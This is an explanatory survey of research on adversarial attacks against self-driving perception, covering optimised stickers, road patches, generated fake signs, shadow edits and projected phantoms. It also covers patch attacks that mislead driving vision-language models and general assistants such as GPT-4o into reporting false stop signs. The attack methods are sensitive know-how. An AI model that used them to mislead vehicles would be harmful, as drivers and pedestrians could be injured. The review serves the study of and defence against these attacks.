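Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that the features account does not cover. They do not transfer between models, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing it can use on normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of the weakness. Gabriel Goh suggested that some visible, robust information may also leak into the relabelled images and help the new classifier. He measured the leak in the version with random labels and found a small effect.

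*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more basic objection to the word "useful" by questioning whether non-robust features are real features at all. Ilyas and his co-authors extracted them from models trained in one particular way, on labelled images. A pattern that helps only such models might be a shortcut of the training method more than a property of cats or stop signs.

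Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often each cause applies. For each model they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights, then ran those four on the original and adversarial images. If the four models' combined answer changed about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, the attack had altered a feature that all the models had learned. If it hardly changed, the attack had exploited a flaw specific to the attacked model, which they call an adversarial bug.

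Very faint attacks relied on bugs in a sizeable share of cases, while stronger ones mostly manipulated shared features. Bug-based and feature-based attacks also responded differently to small edits. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images, ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples built to exploit bugs kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the model returned to the correct label in 85.7% of cases.

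That difference should matter on a road, where the car's view of a sign changes with every frame. An attack based on a bug would probably fail as soon as the angle or light changed, and it would not transfer to a model the attacker had never seen. A roadside attacker is therefore more likely to depend on features that many models share. However, this is an inference from work on small images, since Crawford and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. They also warn that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

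The replication by Crawford and her co-authors also weakens one of the original claims. Ilyas and his co-authors had reported that ordinary training produced a fairly robust classifier when the training set was filtered to contain mostly robust features. In the replication, only 2.0% of the retrained classifier's answers stayed correct under a standard attack, compared with 61.6% for a model trained directly on adversarial examples. Crawford and her co-authors conclude that the filtered images still contain non-robust features.

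### Features that share the same space

A third explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Such a network gives each feature its own direction, but the directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, usually does little harm because only a few features are present in any one image.

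An attacker can slightly activate many features at once. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "stop sign" direction by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.2 raises the stop-sign reading by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, which could match the reading from a real stop sign. This is the same linear argument, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels. A person would see no trace of a stop sign in the image because the attacker did not add one.

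Elhage and her co-authors found that their small networks became easier to attack as they packed more features into each dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and making the models more robust changed the superposition. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that training for robustness affects superposition. This result is consistent with superposition causing the weakness, but robustness training also changes many other things in a network.

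Unlike the account of Ilyas et al., the superposition account does not need the perturbation to carry real information about its target. Both accounts could still be right. Models that pack their features in similar ways would share the resulting weaknesses, and overlaps that depend on a model's random starting weights would look like the bugs Crawford describes.

### Visible patterns and missed changes

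The explanations so far mostly concern faint perturbations, but stickers and patches are easy to see. They may work partly because models give surface patterns more weight than people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always answered "cat", while standard image classifiers mostly answered "elephant".

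A driver can recognise a stop sign with stickers on it from either its octagonal outline or its lettering. The stickers remove some of the evidence for a model that relies more on local patches of colour and pattern. The experiment used general photographs, so it does not show how far sign classifiers share this bias towards texture. A texture such as elephant skin differs from a non-robust feature because it is visible and survives small changes to the pixels. People rely on it less than on the outline.

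The opposite failure occurs when a model's output stays the same despite a change that people consider important. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used a network that can run backwards from output to image. They kept the values that determine the network's answer for one picture and replaced the rest with values from another. The resulting image looked to a person like the second picture, but the network still gave its answer for the first.

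On the road, this would mean that a model plans the same path after a clear lane becomes blocked. This failure is not an adversarial example as defined here, because the model's output stays the same when the person's judgement changes. But it limits how much engineers can gain by making a model less sensitive. A model that ignores stickers because it ignores most changes to a sign may also miss the difference between two speed limits.

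### Do newer driving models have the same weakness?

Most of this theory comes from work on classifiers that assign one label to one picture. Many newer driving models use transformers, networks that compare every part of the input with every other part, and some add a language model that reasons about the scene. Neither change obviously removes the problem, because a transformer still learns to use whatever predicts the right answer, and a language model can only reason about what the image-processing part passes on.

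An early attack on driving VLMs supports this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added noise to whole camera images and optimised it to work across several frames and differently worded instructions. With white-box access to the models, they lowered DriveLM's overall score by 16.97% and Dolphins' by up to 9.64%. These scores combine several measures of the models' answers, so the drops do not translate directly into driving errors.

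Zeng and colleagues tested an attack on two newer designs in 2026. TransFuser uses transformer layers to combine camera and LiDAR data and outputs a path. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, produces its path by passing camera images through a vision transformer and a language model. The attack converts a camera image into a compact code, alters the code slightly, and turns it back into an image. It searches for the alterations that most disturb the transformer's internal features, especially in the part of the image that shows the road. The attacker does not choose the car's new path.

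The researchers counted an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. Attacks succeeded against SimLingo in 87.1% of daytime samples and 86.0% of night samples. They succeeded against TransFuser in 88.2% of ordinary highway scenes and 69.4% of complex junctions. The researchers call the altered images imperceptible based on image-similarity scores rather than tests with human viewers.

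These results depend on the attacker being able to calculate gradients through the transformer part of the model. Zeng and his co-authors also claim that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a transformer. Their transfer tests are the right evidence for that claim, and the attack was much weaker in them. Images designed against SimLingo fooled TransFuser in 12.8% of cases. Images designed against TransFuser fooled SimLingo in 46.7% of cases, but all six attacks they compared in that direction scored between 45% and 51%. This may mean that SimLingo's path shifts under many kinds of image change, even poorly aimed ones.

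The researchers also ran SimLingo in closed loop on ten simulated routes, altering one frame in ten. Without an attack, the car completed every route. Under attack, it completed 17.3% of the distance on average and had 1.5 collisions per route. Another attack, which recoloured the image, cut completion to zero because the car stopped moving on all ten routes. Zeng and his co-authors consider pushing a moving car off course more dangerous than stopping it.

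Both attacks are digital, and the new one takes about 6.7 seconds to prepare each image. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 90 metres in that time, so it would have left the scene the attacker prepared for. The researchers suggest printing the patterns on roadside objects instead, but did not test this in their experiments.

#### Patches and general-purpose models

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) did design an attack for printing, and gave the attacker much less access. They targeted 12 general-purpose multimodal models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen from 2024 and 2025, without using the models' internals. They optimised each patch against three freely available image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They aimed to make the features of a road scene resemble those of a scene with a stop sign. If the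 target models had learned similar features, the patch would mislead them too.

The researchers used 992 street scenes without stop signs. The patch covered about 1% of each image. They asked the models to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers matched the false stop sign. No answers matched without a patch, but adding one made the attack succeed in 40.3% of scenes on GPT-4o, 37.2% on Llama 3.2, 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.

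The attack also changed the models' plans when they were asked what the car should do next. In 37.4% of scenes, GPT-4o chose the action that fitted the false stop sign and gave the sign as its reason. The models share this weakness with object detectors and simple classifiers, but patch methods originally made for those systems did far worse on them, fooling GPT-4o in less than 2% of scenes.

When enlarged, the successful patches show partial traces of the target object, whereas patches from the weaker methods often look like random noise. This fits the idea that an attack transfers when it adds features that many models have learned. The traces also give the patch a little meaning for a person who looks closely.

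In ten real street scenes, the digital patches succeeded in 15 of 40 trials across four models, but printed copies succeeded in only 8 of 40. The tests didn't involve a vehicle, and Guo, Jia and colleagues left out models built for driving, such as Dolphins and DriveLM, because they considered them too closely fitted to particular datasets. The results therefore show how general assistants answer questions about a road, rather than how a car would drive.

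#### Patches and driving VLMs

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to attack Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which the PhysPatch study had excluded or not considered. The attacker could send images to a model and read its answers but could not access its internals. The search for each patch used about 6,000 queries and kept random variations that moved the model's answer closer to a chosen sentence.

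In one scenario, the patch filled the advertising panel of a bus shelter while a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend accelerating. In the other, the patch was on a motorway billboard, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The table gives the share of frames in which the model made the unsafe recommendation, and the share in which its description mentioned the pedestrian.

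| Model | Unsafe advice without attack | Unsafe advice at crossing | Unsafe advice on motorway | Pedestrian mentioned without attack | Pedestrian mentioned under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The unsafe advice also persisted, with the longest run averaging between 6.2 and 7.8 frames. The frames were half a second apart, so a model could be wrong for three seconds or more. The patches were effective when the car was 10 to 25 metres away, where a driver has to decide whether to brake, but stopped working beyond about 30 metres or within 5.

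These rates are much higher than those of PhysPatch, probably in good part because of the difference in access. Fernandez and his co-authors could query a driving model thousands of times, while the PhysPatch patches had to transfer from other networks. The new patches could also be as bold as a printer allows, whereas PhysPatch kept its changes faint. It is unclear whether the new patches were designed for all three driving models, because the paper describes the search as querying Dolphins in one place and "the VLMs" in another. If patches designed only for Dolphins also fooled the other two, the result is stronger evidence of transfer than the researchers claim.

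Fernandez and colleagues also report no test with a random pattern of the same size, so some of the effect could come from putting any large, strange image beside the road. The simulated car moved, but they counted the model's recommendations rather than collisions.

LeapVAD's results show that a model can recognise a hazard and still give dangerous advice. LeapVAD has a separate component that looks for critical objects, and under attack it mentioned the pedestrian more often than the other two models did. But its rates of unsafe advice and pedestrian mentions add up to 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames. Some of these mentions may not mean that it noticed the pedestrian, because the researchers searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", and "no pedestrian ahead" would have counted. Where the model did notice the person, the patch must have changed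 its decision in some way other than hiding them.

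## Can marks that look like dirt, shade or graffiti steer a car?

The billboard patches that misled driving VLMs worked only within a limited range of distances. Any printed pattern has to keep working as the car's view changes, and to go unnoticed it must also look like something people expect on a road. An attacker can build both requirements into the search that produces the pattern.

### One pattern for many views

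Instead of optimising their stop-sign stickers against a single image, as in a typical digital attack, Eykholt and colleagues searched for a pattern that worked well on average across many images of the sign. They photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then made further versions by cropping, brightening and distorting the photographs. For images *x*₁ to *xₙ*, they looked for the pattern *δ* that gives the lowest value of

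*λ* × size(*δ*) + *c*(*δ*) + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*δ*)), *t*).

The last term makes the pattern robust to changes of view. *Tᵢ* fits the pattern onto the sign as it appears in image *i*, *f* is the classifier, and *t* is the label the attacker wants. The loss *J* falls as the classifier becomes more confident in that label.

Suppose the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's label. One pattern reaches a probability of 99% at 10 metres but only 5% at 20 and 30 metres. Its losses are 0.01, 3.0 and 3.0, an average of 2.0. Another pattern reaches 60% at all three distances, for an average loss of 0.51. The search keeps the second pattern because its average loss is lower, even though the first works better at 10 metres.

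The remaining terms restrict the pattern's appearance. The size term penalises large changes in colour, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. A high *λ* gives a fainter pattern, which usually fools the classifier less often. The term *c*(*δ*) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Eykholt and colleagues also limited the changes to areas shaped like graffiti.

None of these terms measures what a person would think of the sign. Later attacks still average over views in some form, but they specify what the change should look like instead of limiting how much the scene changes.

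### Stickers on a sign

Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers on two sign classifiers that they had trained themselves and had white-box access to. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. The other used German data, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and reached 95.7%.

They first photographed the altered stop sign from 15 positions, between about 1.5 and 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. With abstract black and white stickers, the American classifier labelled the sign "speed limit 45" from every position. With stickers that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE" around the word "STOP", it did so from 10 of the 15. The margin was sometimes small. From one position, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 39% and "stop" 30%.

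In the drive-by test, a smartphone filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. The second classifier classified the sign as "speed limit 80" in 87.5% of the sampled frames, close to the 84.8% for the American one. But the researchers had cropped each image to the sign by hand, to match the images they had used to design the stickers. When they cropped less carefully, as a car's own detector would, the classifiers gave the chosen label in only 70% and 60% of cases on average.

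The sticker results therefore come from a real sign on a real road, but they concern recognition alone. No classifier controlled the car.

### Painted lines against an end-to-end model

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, worked entirely in the CARLA simulator, where they painted one or two black lines on the road and measured what the car did. Their main target was an end-to-end model trained to imitate human drivers. It received a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left", and it produced steering, throttle and brake commands.

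The researchers could not calculate gradients through the simulator, so they painted a pattern, let the car drive past it and scored the result. Each search tried 1,000 patterns, 400 chosen at random and 600 by Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that used the earlier scores to choose the next pattern. Each drive took 20 to 40 seconds.

The choice of score made a large difference to how many patterns worked. The researchers first used the sum of the steering angles, because a car that steers hard to one side will leave its lane. On a straight road, 99% of the patterns found this way were harmless. The model had learned to recover from a swerve, so a turn of 10 degrees to the left followed by 10 degrees to the right added up to zero. The researchers then added up the absolute differences from an undisturbed drive, which gives 20 degrees in that example. With this score, 77.3% of the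 patterns pushed the car into the opposite lane on the straight road, and 7.5% led to a collision.

Right-hand bends were the easiest to attack: all 600 guided patterns sent the car into the opposite lane, and 95.2% caused a collision. On left-hand bends, 99.8% sent it into the opposite lane but none caused a collision. The search had tuned these patterns to one stretch of road. Harmful lines were easy to find for that stretch, but the results don't show that one set of lines would work on many roads.

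Boloor and colleagues examined the network's internal activity and found that the lines seemed to resemble a kerb or barrier like those usually in the model's view on left-hand bends. This would explain why it steered left when it should have turned right. They also tried to send the car along a chosen route without crashing it, which was much harder. In 25.9% of attempts, the car went straight on at a junction where it should have turned right, but no attempt made it turn left when it should have gone straight.

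The paper describes the lines as both "unsuspicious" and "conspicuous". Both can be true, since a driver can easily see a black line and still mistake it for a skid mark, but the researchers did not test this with people.

### A dirty patch against lane centring

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied OpenPilot, a driver-assistance product that people use on public roads. It is open-source software that owners can add to many models of car. Its lane-centring function detects the lane lines with a neural network, draws a path midway between them, and calculates the steering needed to follow it. The driver is supposed to watch the road throughout.

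OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so even an extreme error in one camera frame moves a car travelling at 72 km/h sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The attack therefore has to succeed in frame after frame, and each success turns the car a little, which changes the next camera image.

When a patch steers the car, it also changes what the camera sees next, which averaging over a fixed collection of views does not capture. Sato and colleagues instead started from one recording of an ordinary drive. For each frame, they calculated the steering the patch would cause, used equations of motion to work out where the car would be next, and warped the recorded image to show the road from that position. They then improved the patch and repeated the process, guiding the search by rewarding any change that bent the planned path towards one side.

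The patch was the colour of asphalt, with lighter grey marks that imitated dirt. These marks could cover no more than half of the patch and had to be darker than the lane lines. Where the patch covered a real lane line, it carried a copy of that line, so a person would still see the lane in the same place.

The researchers tested the attack by digitally inserting the patch into 40 ten-second recordings from California roads, trying once to steer the car left and once to steer it right in each. An attack counted as successful if the car would leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of drivers' reaction time to a hazard. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the marks were, and the successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. In a survey, most people said they would not take over from the system before the patch took effect.

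These patches were 24 to 36 metres long and wider than a traffic lane. Shorter patches worked less often, but the benefit of modelling the car's movement was clearest with them. At 12 metres, the full method succeeded in 66% of cases, while a patch optimised over random views of one frame never succeeded. Extra white lane lines, painted in the best positions the researchers could find, succeeded in 2.5%. At 36 metres, the full method succeeded in 100% of cases, the single-frame patch in 50% and the painted lines in 54%. The dirt patches outperformed the painted lines at both lengths, so they did more than add a false lane line.

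Sato and colleagues checked the remaining steps one at a time:

- In a closed-loop simulation with a 70-metre patch, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions on each of two roads.
- On a printed road at one-twelfth scale, OpenPilot's real camera device looked at a printed patch. The software chose to steer 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch, and it steered at least 20 degrees to the left in all 12 lighting conditions.
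- In a real Toyota Camry, the car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all 10 attacked runs and in none of the 10 normal ones. Its automatic emergency braking did not stop it.

In the Camry test, the researchers fed a recorded attack into the software where the lane detector's output normally arrives, rather than putting a patch on the road. The test shows that a real car follows false lane lines into an obstacle, and the scale model shows that a printed patch can produce them, but no experiment combined the two on a full-size road. The researchers also designed the patch with full knowledge of a 2019 version of OpenPilot. When they tried patches across three versions of its lane detector, the average transfer rate was 63%.

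### Pictures that detectors read as signs

More recent attacks use image generators to make pictures that the model interprets differently than a person does, rather than marks that look like dirt or graffiti.

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To create a picture, a diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step, guided by a text description. Takami Sato, the lead researcher on the dirty road patch, and his colleagues varied such descriptions until they produced pictures that object detectors identified as stop signs but that seemed irrelevant to people, according to *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The Sato team's method, NDD, relies on the wording alone and does not optimise the picture against a detector.

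*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested NDD again and found that its pictures fooled eight detectors in 45.8% of cases on average if they included the word "STOP", and in 15.3% if they didn't. But 68% of the people surveyed took the pictures with the word for real stop signs, compared with 26% for those without it. The pictures that worked better against detectors were therefore more often just fake signs, which fool people too.

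Ma and colleagues added optimisation to the generator and called the result DiffSign. Their search minimises two terms: one falls as the detector becomes more confident that the picture is a stop sign, and the other falls as the picture better matches a description of the disguise, such as a painted ghost. They measure this match with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text. They leave out the words that describe the sign itself so that the search does not reward a visible "STOP".

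The method needed both terms. Removing the detector term cut the attack's success rate in digital tests to 0.9%. Removing the CLIP term raised it slightly, to 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared.

The researchers also compared which features of a stop sign matter to people and which matter to a detector. They generated pictures from descriptions that each left out one feature, and showed the pictures to 100 people.

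| Feature left out | Recognised as a stop sign by people | Recognised as a stop sign by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Lettering | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All of these | 16% | 54% |

People depended most on the lettering, which the detector hardly needed, and DiffSign exploits this difference. The detector did worst when the picture lacked the right shape, which does not fit the simple account that models rely on texture and people rely on outlines. However, the researchers made only three pictures for each description, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

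Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. A detector found the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The false stop signs worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, while pictures that imitated a Chinese 5 km/h limit worked in more than 96% in all conditions. The stop-sign posters also fooled six detectors not used to design them, in 64% to 100% of frames. An older attack that optimised individual pixels had worked far less well on other detectors. In digital tests it fooled the detector used to design it in 98.6% of cases, but three of the seven others in less than 2%.

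A picture had to be detected from far away to affect the car's driving. In a simulation, a car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all 10 runs but never for the NDD or pixel-based pictures. The detector recognised the pixel-based picture only when the car was already close, too late to affect its decision. Two production cars from unnamed makers also displayed the false signs on their screens.

The researchers surveyed 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. But just 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so it looked out of place to many people.

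### A search through shadows and wet roads

Somebody has to add posters and stickers to the scene. Wang and colleagues asked whether changes in the look of the road itself, like those weather or sunlight might cause, could have the same effect. Their method, MIRAGE, attacks a mapping model, which turns pictures from cameras around the car into an overhead map of the road's edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. The planner then chooses a path that stays inside the edges.

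MIRAGE starts from recorded pictures of a real scene and searches in five steps:

1. An encoder compresses each picture into a code, from which a diffusion model trained on driving scenes can rebuild it. Starting from this code keeps the search at the same place.
2. MIRAGE alters the code slightly, adds a limited amount of noise, and lets the diffusion model turn the result back into a picture. Because the noise is limited, buildings and vehicles stay roughly where they were.
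3. The diffusion model also receives the true layout of the road, so that it draws the same lanes.
4. The mapping model, MapTR, processes the new pictures, and MIRAGE calculates which change to the codes would make its map worse.
5. CLIP checks whether the pictures are changing in the direction of a phrase such as "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface". The search pays a penalty if they are not, or if buildings and sky begin to look distorted.

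Steps 2 to 5 repeat 30 times. The attacker needs white-box access to the mapping model but not to the planner.

In digital tests, Wang and colleagues tried to remove real road boundaries in 100 scenes and add false ones in another 100. They compared the MIRAGE attack with faint noise over the whole image and with a digitally inserted roadside patch. A separate planner then computed a path on each corrupted map.

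| Attack | Change in boundaries detected | Planned path leaves the road | Planned path stops short or swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing, whole-image noise | −72.0% | 55% | 34% |
| Removing, patch | −19.2% | 39% | 20% |
| Removing, MIRAGE | −57.7% | 52% | 33% |
| Adding, whole-image noise | −20% | 11% | 25% |
| Adding, patch | −1% | 3% | 5% |
| Adding, MIRAGE | +21% | 15% | 33% |

MIRAGE removed somewhat fewer boundaries than the noise did, but it was the only method that added any, raising the average from about 9 per scene to 10.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that shadows on a straight road form lines that resemble a road edge. Guiding the search with a phrase about shadows or wet surfaces helped MIRAGE add boundaries slightly more often, increasing the rate from 20.9% to between 23.4% and 23.9%. It did not help remove them, as the attack removed 57.7% with or without the shadow phrase.

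In the paper, MIRAGE corrupted 96% of planned trajectories, but this counts any path with even a slightly worse planner score, and the weak patch reached 95% on the same measure. The shares of paths that leave the road or stop short are more informative, though they also need to be compared with the mapping model's ordinary mistakes. The model missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of unaltered samples, although most of these misses were small. Among 50 of its worst unaltered cases, 28% of planned paths left the road.

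A real shadow that crosses from one camera's view into the next must also line up in both, but MIRAGE does not impose this condition. It changes each camera's picture separately and relies on the mapping model's combined output to keep the pictures consistent. Wang and colleagues say the changes are coherent in practice, but some of the altered scenes may not match any pattern of light that could fall on a road.

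The researchers tested whether the attack would transfer by giving the same pictures to VAD, an end-to-end model they had not used in the search. When the goal was to remove boundaries, VAD's planned path moved by 0.54 metres on average, compared with 0.46 metres for both whole-image noise and the patch. Most of that movement may therefore be a reaction to any disturbance of the image, with a small extra effect from MIRAGE.

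#### Realism without human judges

The claim that MIRAGE's pictures look natural rests on the judgments of two VLMs. They rated whether each picture was realistic without being told which ones had been altered. The VLMs accepted 79.9% and 84.4% of MIRAGE's pictures, compared with 96.5% and 98.5% of unaltered ones. They accepted 52% and 28% of the noisy pictures, and at most 8.5% of the pictures with a patch.

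Both VLMs ranked the methods in the same order, but they often disagreed about individual pictures. Their agreement was between 0.12 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Wang and colleagues point out that this measure gives low values when nearly all answers are "yes". A more basic problem is that no people took part, and the VLMs may overlook oddities that a person would notice. The VLMs also judged whether a picture looked real, which does not show whether a driver would still see the road's edges in the right places.

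Standard image-cleaning filters undid less of MIRAGE's effect than of the noise attack's, which is consistent with MIRAGE adding broad shadows and stains instead of fine speckle.

#### Chalk on a closed road

Wang and colleagues then tested the attack on a private road on a university site. They filmed the road from the roof of a car, ran MIRAGE on the footage and prompted it for "patterns on the ground". Two people copied the rough outlines of the patterns onto the asphalt in chalk, without trying to match the shading or texture. The researchers filmed the road again and ran MapTR on the new footage.

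The drawing meant to remove boundaries erased the central divider from MapTR's map but left both road edges. The drawing meant to add boundaries added a nonexistent pedestrian crossing and a small piece of false boundary. The digital versions had much larger effects, and the one for removal erased every element of the map.

The chalk test shows that a crude drawing can change the map in roughly the intended direction. It was done at one location, and the researchers report no comparison with a random chalk drawing, which might also have disrupted MapTR's output. The car was not driving itself, so the test doesn't show whether it would have swerved or stopped. The researchers also acknowledge that a driver would notice chalk more easily than the faint shading MIRAGE produces. The physical evidence for MIRAGE is therefore limited to visible marks on the ground, and its realistic shadows have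 been shown to work only digitally.

### When the change of viewpoint causes the error

Optimisation over views treats a changing viewpoint as an obstacle. In other cases, the difference between viewpoints is what produces the error.

Ordinary stripes can do this to a pair of cameras. Stereo software finds the same detail in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted. It then calculates

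distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a detail on a board 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. If the board carries identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image, shifts of 10 and 30 pixels match equally well, which would put the board at 30 or 10 metres. A person sees a striped board and can judge from its surroundings roughly where it stands. The software can recover the right distance from the board's edges, which match in only one way, so the stripes cause most trouble where they fill the whole area being compared.

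Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a pattern for the side of a vehicle that exploits steady changes in viewing angle. As a self-driving car passes, its detector misplaces the vehicle a little further in each frame. If the errors were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres in frames half a second apart, a stationary vehicle would seem to be moving sideways at 0.6 metres per second. The tracker and prediction model would treat this as a vehicle cutting into the lane, and the planner would brake.

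Eykholt and colleagues wanted the same error from every angle, whereas Ju and colleagues want an error that grows at a steady rate. Their objective therefore rewards displacement in the chosen direction and penalises uneven steps between frames. It also keeps the vehicle's detected size, orientation and confidence close to normal, because a vehicle that vanished or changed shape would not look like one cutting in. They optimise the pattern against the detector and need no access to the tracker, prediction model or planner, but they use their own downstream pipeline to find which false movement would disturb planning most.

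The researchers tested the attack on 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by digitally adding the pattern to vehicles. The attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. For two common types of scenario, they designed the pattern using four fifths of the recordings and tested it on the rest. They had too few recordings of the other types, so they designed and tested each pattern on the same scene, which is an easier test.

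The scenarios also favoured the attacker, because Ju and colleagues selected vehicles that were ahead of the car, close to its path and seen from a sufficiently changing angle. The footage was recorded and did not change when the planner braked, so the experiment shows that the planner decided to brake but not what would happen afterwards.

Ju and colleagues call the camouflage natural and easy to use on a parked vehicle. The style controls in their search only smooth fine noise and avoid colours that a printer cannot reproduce. As with the first stop-sign stickers, the search includes no measure of how a passer-by would interpret the result.

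## What if the model acts on pictures, texts or objects that people disregard?

The camouflage on the parked vehicle depicts nothing and causes a detector to estimate a position incorrectly. A model can also act wrongly after recognising everything in the scene correctly. A driver recognises a stop sign in an advertisement too, but knows that it isn't an instruction to stop. Such attacks may not need an optimised pattern, because an ordinary picture, a few words or a cardboard box can be enough.

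### Pictures that cars treat as real

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues use "phantom" for a picture without depth that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. They tested two hardware generations of the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but does not control the car. In one experiment, they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road. The Tesla, with its cruise control set to 18 miles per hour, detected a person and braked to 14.

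*Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a second experiment, in which a television screen beside the car's path played a McDonald's advertisement. The researchers had inserted a stop sign into one corner of the picture for half a second. Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road.

A sign had to appear for longer to fool the Tesla than to fool the Mobileye device. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a 2020 Wired article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, reports that a sign shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and one shown for 0.125 seconds fooled the Mobileye. On their website, the researchers say that the Tesla stopped for a sign lasting 0.125 seconds. That figure conflicts with the half second in *Demo* and matches Wired's figure for the Mobileye, so the longer duration is safer to quote for the Tesla.

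The lamp flickers too fast for the eye to see, but the sign appeared for half a second, so anyone looking at the corner of the screen where it appeared would have seen it. The researchers developed an algorithm to find parts of the picture that attract little attention, and their attack relies on the driver looking elsewhere. Even a driver who noticed the sign would have no reason to obey it, which makes this a semantic-level attack.

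Nassi and his co-authors blame the way engineers train object detectors. A detector learns to match outlines, edges and colours, and its training images did not include projections labelled as fakes. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have shown that the projected pedestrian had no depth, but the researchers believe the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and relied on the camera alone.

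Such a policy can be reasonable even for a car that strongly suspects a fake. Let *p* be the probability that the pedestrian is real, *H* the harm of hitting a real one, and *B* the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice whenever

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake for the picture whenever *p*, the probability that a person is there, is above about 0.1%. Nassi told Wired that a car would probably have some accidents if it ignored every obstacle that its other sensors missed.

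Charlie Miller, then the lead vehicle-security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, replied in the same article that the trick would not work on LiDAR, because LiDAR measures distance regardless of what a billboard shows. His argument holds up well for the phantom pedestrian, since there is no body to reflect the laser. It is weaker for the phantom stop sign, because the billboard is a real flat surface that LiDAR would detect. To reject the sign, the car would also have to check whether that surface had the size and shape of a sign. The researchers did not test cars with LiDAR, and their results are little evidence about Teslas built since 2020.

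#### A speed limit in a lottery advertisement

Phantoms also work when printed. Before designing a printed phantom for *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) checked which features the Mobileye 630 PRO uses to recognise a sign. They projected some signs in colours that no real sign has and others onto the leaves of a tree. The device recognised them all, which suggests that it relied on shape and ignored colour and surroundings.

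The researchers then chose a lottery advertisement whose winning numbers looked like speed limits. They changed a 35 to a 30, because the Mobileye did not recognise limits of 35 km/h, and attached the printed advertisement to the back of a car. When a second car followed it around a closed car park, the Mobileye reported a limit of 30 km/h.

The device also reported a limit of 50 km/h, and the 50 was already in the original advertisement. The untouched advertisement could presumably have caused the same error. Nassi, Shams and their co-authors say that the attack makes cars slow down or speed up, but the device they tested only displays a limit to the driver. They describe two demonstrations and give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the error occurs.

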